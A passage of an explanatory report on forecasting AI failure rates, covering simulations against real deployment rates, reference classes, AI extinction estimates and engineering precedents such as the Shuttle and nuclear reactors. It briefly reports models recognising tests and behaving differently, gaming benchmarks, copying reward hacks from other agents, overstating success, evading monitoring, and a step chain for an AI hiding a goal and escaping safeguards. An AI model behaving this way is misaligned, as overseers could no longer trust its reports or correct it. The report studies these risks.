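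The paper also reports how often models failed on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Simulation's forecast, per 100,000 replies | Previous model's real rate, per 100,000 | Real rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
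| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the failure rate on difficult prompts (first column) into the rate in real use (last column). For sexual content, the model failed about 60 times as often on difficult prompts as in real use, and for violence, more than 1,200 times as often. For wrongdoing and extremism, it never failed on the difficult prompts but sometimes failed in real use.

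The previous model's real rate was about as good a forecast as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation's error was smaller in 8 of 11. Developers most need to foresee these changes, but nobody can identify the categories until the real rates are known. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases with changes this large, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

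The developer's previous model was thus a good reference class here, although Gray Swan's results suggest that a developer's models in general are a poor one. The two findings are compatible because the last version of a product, with the same users, is a much narrower class than all of a developer's models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were closely related models in the same product, and the researchers measured both on ordinary conversations with the same grader.

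The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. The change in what users asked mattered less, though they warn that it might matter more after a big change in what a model can do.

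The researchers filed their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts. The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the first forecasts and 0.006 with the second. Correcting an error they found after seeing the outcomes changed the second value to 0.047, and they say that result should not count as confirmation. They published all three results, so readers can see how much the later choices changed them.

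Simulation works less well for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. The refund agent's two main reference classes, the managers' and the critic's, both had far fewer serious incidents per action than that, so a simulation of that size could not tell them apart.

An agent is also harder to simulate than a chatbot, because its actions change the world outside the conversation. A test that let the refund agent make real payments could cause the losses it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had an AI model imitate the responses of outside tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. Once this model had enough background information, a separate model could no longer distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in both. These results show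 that the simulation was realistic for a model already in use, but forecasting the behaviour of a new model is harder.

Researchers outside the large developers can sometimes measure real use directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. These figures are near the low end of Gray Swan's range, but they can't be used to check it because the models, tasks and definitions differ.

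### Why behaviour can change after the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and if it behaves better, the measured failure rate will be too low. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model acts on that knowledge, but according to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

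Training can have a similar effect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. One advantage of using earlier systems as the reference class is that nobody trained them to produce a reassuring incident record.

Developers also change instructions and safeguards between test and release. In Kouremetis's study, strict instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions meant to stop them. If a company tests the refund agent with one set of instructions and releases it with another, it has tested a somewhat different product.

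Other agents can affect the failure rate even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat being accepted copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If refund agents at different shops could read each other's records, a rate measured by testing one agent at a time would be too low. Their failures would also not be independent, although the beta calculation requires them to be.

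### When a test run can stand for a real use

The company would have the strongest case for treating test runs and real uses as exchangeable if it tested the exact version of the agent it will release, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards, on a random sample of the complaints the agent will face. The agent would have to behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test. The company would also have to count the same outcome in both settings, since a bad reply may not lead to a serious incident.

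Before release, no company can meet all these conditions, because the future complaints do not exist yet. It could make the weaker assumption that its forecast will be about as wrong as earlier forecasts were. Suppose a simulation predicts 10 overpayments per 100,000 complaints. An error equal to the median in OpenAI's comparisons would put the real rate at about 7 or 15 per 100,000, and one as large as the worst for GPT-5.4 could put it at 210. But those errors come from forecasts about chat models, and many of the failures were objectionable text. The company would still have to decide whether a payment agent belongs in the same reference class as those models, so it would face the same problem with past forecasts as with past deployments.

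The company can test the assumption once the agent is in use, but only if it keeps collecting the right data. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers firms that release updates without a live trial if their test results are good enough, and so stop measuring real outcomes for those updates. If good test scores for a customer-support agent stopped leading to solved problems, the remaining trials might show nothing unusual. The paper recommends running live trials on a random sample of the approved updates. Random selection makes the sample representative of all approved updates, whereas a company that chose which ones to try could favour those it expected to do well.

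## Forecasting studies and estimates for harms without precedent

A company that cannot test its refund agent on a fair sample of future complaints has to start from past cases of some kind. There is reasonable evidence that people forecast better when they do this, mostly from building projects, investments and politics, where similar cases are plentiful. Researchers have done much less to test how forecasters should choose between reference classes, and some of the harms people fear most from AI may have no similar past cases.

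### The outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the likely obstacles, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Their best-known illustration is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel in the 1970s. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate but had not thought to use it. The team ended up taking eight years.

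The story is only one case, and people retell it because the outside view turned out to be right. The expert also picked the comparison teams from memory.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) reported two more systematic studies in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View*. In the first, private equity investors forecast the return on a current deal and then listed comparable past deals. They tended to expect a higher return from the current deal than the comparable ones had earned, even though they had chosen the comparisons themselves. In the second, on film revenues, a wider set of similar films gave better forecasts than the single film that first came to mind.

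The largest experiment is a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained control group. The organisers assigned the training at random, so it probably caused the improvement, but comparison classes were only one of several techniques it taught. Forecasters who said they had used comparison classes also tended to be more accurate. However, they chose when to use one and which to use, and careful people may use them more often.

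The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, sorts projects by type, so the forecaster does not choose the class. It then adds a percentage to the budget according to how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had found in 2002 that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. For rail, the method adds 40% if the client accepts a 50% risk and 57% if it accepts a 20% risk. For a planned Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million, these additions gave budgets of £357 million and £400 million. The planners had allowed about £320 million, including contingencies. The city later changed the route, so the final cost is not a reliable test of the forecast.

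Fixing the reference class by project type stops an analyst from choosing a favorable class for each client. This works because there are hundreds of past projects and everyone agrees on which ones are railways, but people don't agree on whether the refund agent is a chatbot or a payment system.

### Giving base rates to AI forecasters

Researchers can ask an AI forecaster the same question with and without a base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, put 100 questions to four AI models from 2024, using 38 sets of instructions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

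One instruction was to give the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details. In the study's main analysis, this improved the score by 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. In a simpler analysis, the improvement was 0.016 and statistically significant. An instruction to consider several reference classes improved the score by 0.004 and 0.009 in the same two analyses, but neither result was significant. Asking for "Bayesian reasoning" made the forecasts significantly worse in both analyses. In a second study with six models, no combination of instructions gave a robust improvement.

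The models had to choose their own reference class and recall its frequency from training, so a poor result could reflect a bad choice of class, a wrong frequency or a failure to use the frequency. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, removed the first two possible causes by supplying a base rate for each type of question. The base rates had a negligible effect on his AI forecaster, which could search the web and data sources for better information, but they helped a simple baseline that used no language model.

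That baseline, which used the market price where a prediction market existed and the base rate elsewhere, was hard to beat. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, it scored 69.9 on 400 questions. Murphy's own system scored 73.3, and none of the three other AI forecasters he compared was significantly better than the baseline overall. On the questions without a market, base rates alone scored 58.3 and Murphy's system scored 62.7.

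These results suggest that a base rate is most useful to someone with little other information, such as a company before its first release. They don't show which base rate the company should use. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has the same gap. It instructs AI forecasters to establish the base rate for "the relevant reference class", as if there were only one. None of these studies compared classes that forecasters chose before seeing the frequencies with classes they chose afterwards.

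Rare events also make forecasters look better than they are. If a fraction b of events happen, always answering b gives a Brier score of b(1−b), where lower is better. The score is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0099 when 1% do, although in both cases the forecaster has shown no ability to tell which events will happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares AI forecasts on 3,000 prediction-market questions with a base rate for each group of questions.

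### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a reliable theory, or by judgment backed by a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

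Narayanan and Kapoor object to induction on the grounds that AI extinction has no reference class. They add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has a clearly correct class. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder to compare with past events. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but they say these comparisons don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control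 of it.

They contrast AI with asteroids, which have not caused human extinction either. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency, so they can estimate how often larger, unobserved impacts occur. AI failures have no comparable relationship, so records of minor ones, such as a mistaken refund, can't be used in the same way to estimate the probability of human extinction.

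Forecasts vary widely when forecasters have no reference class or theory to work from. In a 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart.

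Freitas-Groff, who has compiled reference classes for AI catastrophe, replies to this kind of scepticism in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Even if people disagree about the right class, Freitas-Groff argues, some candidates are more plausible than others, and the spread of their frequencies gives an idea of what is reasonable. A reader can at least see which comparisons someone must accept to reach a high or low figure. The concession that classes become less reliable gradually strengthens this reply, because it implies that a poor class should still give a wide range.

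A second reply is that governments cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. If a restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth its cost when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the restriction as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than that, whether or not it names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is the political argument that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it limits their freedom, and that stating a guess as a percentage doesn't provide such a reason. They object only to using these estimates in public policy and accept that companies may find them helpful.

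Their claim about track records is weaker. They imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event, and the other does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average disadvantage in Brier score is

∫ (0.01 − p)² dp, from 0 to 0.01, which is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003.

Luck makes each score vary by about 0.2, so it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect whether a forecaster habitually overestimates rare risks.

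But they gave the two forecasters different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation suggests that about 80,000 events would be enough. Only about 800 of these would have a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters agree on all the others. A test could therefore use just those 800, which is demanding but possible. Whether skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to forecasting human extinction caused by AI again depends on which events count as similar.

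### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same problem in 2008. Hanson wanted to forecast the effects of advanced AI from earlier jumps in economic growth, mainly the beginnings of farming and industry. After each one, the economy doubled far more often than before. If another jump of similar size followed, the world economy might double in weeks or months instead of years. On this view, AI would transform the whole economy, but no single system would suddenly take over the world.

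Yudkowsky replied that the outside view had been shown to work on cases that closely resemble each other, such as students estimating when they will finish an essay. He thought the growth rates of farming and industry were a poor guide to a machine that could improve its own intelligence, because the machine would work through a different cause. Neither farming nor industry had changed the human brain. He preferred to reason about what such a machine could do.

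Hanson's reference class has only two or three members, and its boundaries are open to dispute, but people who predict unprecedented growth rates have a harder time being convincing when they must explain why history offers nothing similar. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning can use information that a frequency leaves out, but it has no record of successful forecasts about superintelligence to judge it by.

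In a later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase to end arguments. Critics also speak of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff agrees that a class should begin a discussion rather than end it. But if forecasters can adjust the starting figure without limit, two people who accept the same class can still reach any answer they want.

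### Counting past catastrophes

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used the whole history of large disasters as his reference class. He combined lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour, and expressed the deaths in each as a share of the world's population. He counted 51 catastrophes since 1500 under his looser definition, and 11 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade.

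The table converts his counts into the chance of at least one catastrophe in 25 years. That chance is 1 − e^(−25λ) if catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year.

| What counts | Period | Rate per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser definition | Since 1500: 51 events | about 0.10 | 91% |
| Looser definition | Since year 0: 80 events | about 0.04 | 63% |
| At least 1% of people killed within a decade | Since 1500: 11 events | about 0.02 | 41% |
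| At least 10% of people killed | Steinhardt's fitted trend | 0.002 | 5% |

The same history gives answers ranging from 5% to 91%. Two of the rows differ only in their starting date. The rate is higher since 1500, which Steinhardt thinks is probably just because historians have better records of recent disasters, though the world may have become more dangerous. The rate has been much lower since about 1960, so a forecaster who started there would get a lower figure and could argue that modern farming and medicine justify it.

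Steinhardt's trend says that the frequency of a catastrophe is inversely proportional to the share of people it kills. Extending it to everyone gives

0.02 × (1% / 100%) = 0.0002 extinctions per year,

or one every 5,000 years. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, in which that rate would predict about 60 extinctions. Nobody could be here to count if one had happened, but the trend surely fails somewhere before 100%. Killing the last few people is much harder than killing the first tenth. Steinhardt does not extend it that far, and his data already depart from it at the other end, where disasters that killed about 0.1% of people are less common than it predicts.

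The count also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. All 17 of his strictly defined catastrophes, including those before 1500, were wars, famines or epidemics. He notes that many new technologies have appeared and none has caused such a disaster by itself, which is a reason for optimism. But he also thinks AI shares features with past causes of catastrophe, because it can copy itself, adapt and coordinate. He therefore added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% in the last row, for a total of 15%. Those 10 points are his personal judgment, informed but not determined by the historical record.

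### Averaging many distant classes

Freitas-Groff instead collected several reference classes that an AI with superhuman general abilities might belong to. He used each class to estimate the chance of human extinction within 50 years, then weighted the estimates and averaged them in two ways.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
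| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other known threats of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| All classes, with his weights | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The two overall figures differ by a factor of more than 100. An arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities after multiplying each by its weight. The geometric mean works on the odds, p/(1−p), and multiplies them after raising each to the power of its weight:

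combined odds = (odds 1)^(w₁) × (odds 2)^(w₂) × …

If the weights are the forecaster's probabilities that each class is the right comparison, the arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability, as it did for the refund agent's classes. A geometric mean is a compromise between opinions, and a single tiny figure can greatly reduce it. Freitas-Groff's list of threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of at most 10^−660. Taken literally, that figure would make the geometric mean several million times smaller, even with a weight of only 1%. He avoids this by replacing zeros with the next-smallest value, which is sensible but is one more choice that affects the result.

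The estimate also depends on the weights. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species comparison and the next most to known extinction threats. If a forecaster used only those two, with two thirds of the weight on species, the arithmetic mean would be 4.5% and the geometric mean 0.046%. Reversing the weights would halve the arithmetic mean to 2.2% and cut the geometric mean to less than a tenth of its value, 0.004%. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the estimate more than reversing the weights does.

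Estimates within the species class differ much more, depending on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the starting figure is 50%. Freitas-Groff points out that other great apes are intelligent too and have not, as far as he knows, wiped out any species. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He uses all three figures. But everyone already knows that humans caused the extinctions, so a critic can defend a class of one and a sceptic a class of 450 without making any factual mistake.

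The estimate based on earlier inventions starts from the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior as the one for the refund agent. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate after n inventions is 0.5/(n+1). His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions, which would fit a list of individual inventions. His highest, 6.3%, corresponds to about seven, which would fit a short list of broad categories. Merging similar inventions raises the estimated risk about tenfold, even though the historical record is the same. The class could never have included an extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

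Changing the definition of the harm changes the result even more. Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's resources such an AI would control, using comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments control. His averages range from roughly 16% to 26%. Control of resources need not be harmful, since people might decide what the AI does with them. But anyone who calls both outcomes "AI catastrophe" could quote either 0.03% or 26% from the same document.

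Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive. It is most useful for showing these dependencies. His 0.032% estimate is not precise to two significant figures.

### Probabilities that depend on the language of description

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that this instability would remain even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable ways of describing the world lead to about the same figure once the evidence is in. The essay claims that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike the chance of a large asteroid impact, where observations of orbits bring different models into agreement.

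The argument uses a formal version of the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. A hypothesis that takes k bits to write as a computer program gets a prior proportional to 2^(−k). The length depends on the programming language, since one language may have a short word for "an AI that deceives its makers" where another requires a long definition. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large if their basic concepts are very different. Hájek found a similar dependence on language in the logical account of probability.

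Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of hypotheses gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. In the first language, the dangerous group is 5 bits shorter, so it is 32 times as probable as the safe one. In the second it is 5 bits longer, and the ratio is reversed. Then:

first language: (32/33) × 90% + (1/33) × 1% ≈ 87%

second language: (1/33) × 90% + (32/33) × 1% ≈ 4%.

Evidence could move someone from the second set of odds to the first only if it were 1,024 times as probable under the dangerous hypotheses as under the safe ones. The essay argues that such evidence won't arrive, because both groups of hypotheses predict the same uneventful history until a catastrophe occurs. People may even interpret the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds many serious software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is escaping human control, and another that the warning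 will lead governments to regulate AI in time.

The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is too strong. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a thousand safe years would be only 0.004%, so those years would be overwhelming evidence against that hypothesis. The argument holds for hypotheses in which the danger begins only when AI reaches some level it has not yet reached, because they predict safety until then. Many people's fears about AI take this form, but such hypotheses often predict smaller failures along the way, which researchers can look for.

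The essay also objects to vague definitions of the harm. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm that the loss was permanent, since a recovery might still follow, so a forecaster has to substitute something observable. Two forecasters may choose different substitutes and so estimate the probabilities of different events. Extinction is much easier to recognise, so this objection has less force against estimates like Freitas-Groff's.

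Its proposed remedy is for people who disagree to name, in advance, an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and to agree whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One example is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power without human direction. Such an event could have a measurable frequency long before the catastrophe does. But they would still have to agree how much closer the event brought the world to catastrophe, and there is no record of that either.

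### Splitting a harm into steps

Another way to handle a harm with no precedent is to break it into steps that do have precedents. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed the idea furthest for AI. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the first task is to estimate the risk without AI, relying heavily on historical base rates and case studies. Experts then estimate how much AI adds, which the method calls uplift. For a cyberattack, the calculation is

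expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection and encrypting the victim's files. Each estimate has a range, and a computer draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total.

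*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and concluded that AI at the time increased the risk in seven of them. For one scenario, nine experts estimated the uplift by considering questions like "if an AI could solve this benchmark task, how likely would the attack be to succeed?" Language models simulating experts provided the other estimates. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

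The method can leave only a few steps without precedent. No earlier system both handled complaints and made payments, as the refund agent does, but there are plenty of records of people impersonating customers and of banks stopping suspicious transfers. The company would need to guess only how often a fraudster can talk the agent into paying.

Every step, however, needs its own reference class. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) put the chance of successfully creating malware without AI at 25% in its scenario. That figure would differ for amateurs and professionals, or for simple and advanced malware. The cyberattack study faced the usual trade-off between narrow and broad classes. Its researchers used broad categories of attack steps rather than modelling one particular network, partly because data are sparse at that level of detail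 and partly because one network could not represent the others.

Splitting the harm can also give someone more room to steer the answer. In this invented example, a fraudster needs three things to go right, and the company has two defensible classes for each:

| Step | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the identity check | 10% (fraud against call centres) | 30% (fraud through web forms) |
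| Persuading the agent to pay | 1% (ordinary customers' tricks) | 3% (professional testers' tricks) |
| Receiving the money before anyone stops it | 30% (bank transfers) | 90% (store credit) |
| All three | 0.03% | 0.81% |

The two rates for each step differ by only a factor of three, but the totals differ by a factor of 27. If a shop faces 100 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3% with the lower rates and 56% with the higher ones. The company's 5% limit lies between these two figures.

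If a manager chose each of the three reference classes by coin toss, the errors would usually partly cancel, and all three choices would give the lower rate only one time in eight. A manager who prefers the lower rate at every step gets three low choices every time. Each choice looks minor by itself, so a reviewer who checked the steps separately might object to none of them.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely than estimated. Suppose two steps each succeed 10% of the time. If they are independent, both succeed 1% of the time, but if the same skilled fraudsters succeed at both, the figure could be as high as 10%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. The work of checking the assumption grows quickly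 with the size of the model, because n quantities form n(n−1)/2 pairs that might be related, or 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten.

SaferAI asked experts to review its baselines, and tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he assessed. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and spotting a planted error is easier than choosing between two plausible reference classes.

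A historical baseline of attacks without AI will also become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, expect that as attackers use AI in less obvious ways, there will be few recent attacks that clearly did not involve it. Forecasters will have to choose between a reference class of recent attacks, which may have involved AI, and one of older attacks, which were made against older defences.

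For an AI that escapes human control, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no baseline without AI. A forecaster could still divide the harm into steps, such as an AI forming a harmful goal, hiding it, getting past its safeguards and gaining enough power to do great damage. Laboratory tests and recorded incidents provide some evidence about deception and evaded safeguards. The last step matters most but has no historical frequency, so an estimate of the whole chain would depend on a guess. Murray and colleagues' method also selects scenarios in a way that favours attacks that have been common in the past, and they say it probably underestimates the total when most of it comes from rare, very large losses.

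## How engineering and medicine decided which past cases count

Engineers and doctors have been choosing reference classes for much longer than AI companies, often to decide whether to approve a launch, a licence or a new drug. The Space Shuttle and nuclear power later had records long enough to check some of those choices. Medicine has the most developed written rules for choosing a reference class.

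### Rockets that carried people

A failed seal in a solid-fuel booster caused the Space Shuttle Challenger to break up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official accident report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

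The range safety officer had estimated the boosters' reliability from all earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought this rate was too high because it included the first few flights of new rockets, which exposed design errors. He estimated a rate of perhaps 1 in 50 for mature rockets. Special care over parts and inspection might lower it to below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the time.

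The Shuttle went on to fly 135 times, with two boosters on each flight, so it is possible to see how each figure would have done:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance that one booster fails | Shuttles lost to boosters in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier solid rockets | 1 in 24 | 11 expected |
| Mature rockets | 1 in 50 | 5.3 expected |
| Mature rockets, with special care | 1 in 100 | 2.7 expected |
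| The level Feynman thought out of reach | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 expected |
| What happened | 1 in 270 | 1 |

The unadjusted record greatly overstated the risk of a Shuttle booster failure. If that failure rate had applied, the chance of losing at most one Shuttle to a booster failure would have been less than 1 in 7,000. Adjusting for maturity and care moved the estimate in the right direction, and the final estimate is consistent with the outcome. The test is imperfect, though, because NASA redesigned the booster joints after losing Challenger on the 25th flight.

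NASA officials had made a similar argument for leaving out the old rockets, which were unmanned. They wrote that the probability of success for a vehicle with people on board was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also noticed that the officials cited the high success rate of earlier manned programmes after rejecting history as a guide.

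That was also a reference class, and a small one. By the date of NASA's document, February 1985, the United States had launched people into space 46 times without losing a crew in flight. The formula used earlier for the refund agent company's twelve clean releases puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6%. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a failure. Even the claim of near-perfect mission success depended on what counted as a failure, since Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon and the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts happened on the ground.

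NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. The program ended with 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the true rate had been the engineers' 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At management's figure, it would have been about one in a million. The managers had good reason to expect a lower rate than the old rockets', but the record didn't show how much lower, and they assumed it was several thousand times lower.

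NASA's treatment of the Shuttle's main engines shows how redefining failure can remove every case from a reference class. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When many of the Shuttle's blades cracked, NASA officials proposed counting only blades that had broken completely. Feynman observed that by this definition no engine had yet failed. The officials also defended a running limit of 1,375 seconds by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

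Feynman discounted some old failures of the Shuttle's engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time, and engineers had apparently fixed many of the causes. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so the full record implied roughly 1 failure in 31 engine flights. Feynman allowed for the repairs but still assumed at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500 engine flights, and then added the risk from known problems that nobody had solved. An AI company that has fixed the cause of an old incident could likewise lower its estimated failure rate, but it should still allow for faults it has not found.

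His allowance for mature rockets is harder to apply to AI. A company that replaces its model every few months never has a mature product in his sense, so it may be fairer to compare each release with other systems' first few flights.

### Which meltdowns belong in the count

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No large American power reactor had melted down, so his team estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and from the chains of failures that could leave a core without cooling. Their estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The commission withdrew its support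 for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

Analysts could then count actual accidents. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) counted four reactor meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in the combined 14,500 years that the world's civilian power reactors had run. That gives a rate of about 1 in 3,600 per reactor-year, which they rounded down to 1 in 5,000 to be cautious. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated 1 in 3,704.

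Other choices of what to count, up to the Fukushima accident in 2011, give different rates. The reactor-years in the last three rows are approximate.

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| The same, with Three Mile Island | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
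| All five reactors, with five partial meltdowns in early power reactors | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| All five reactors, without Chernobyl's design | 4 | 14,100 | 1 in 3,500 |
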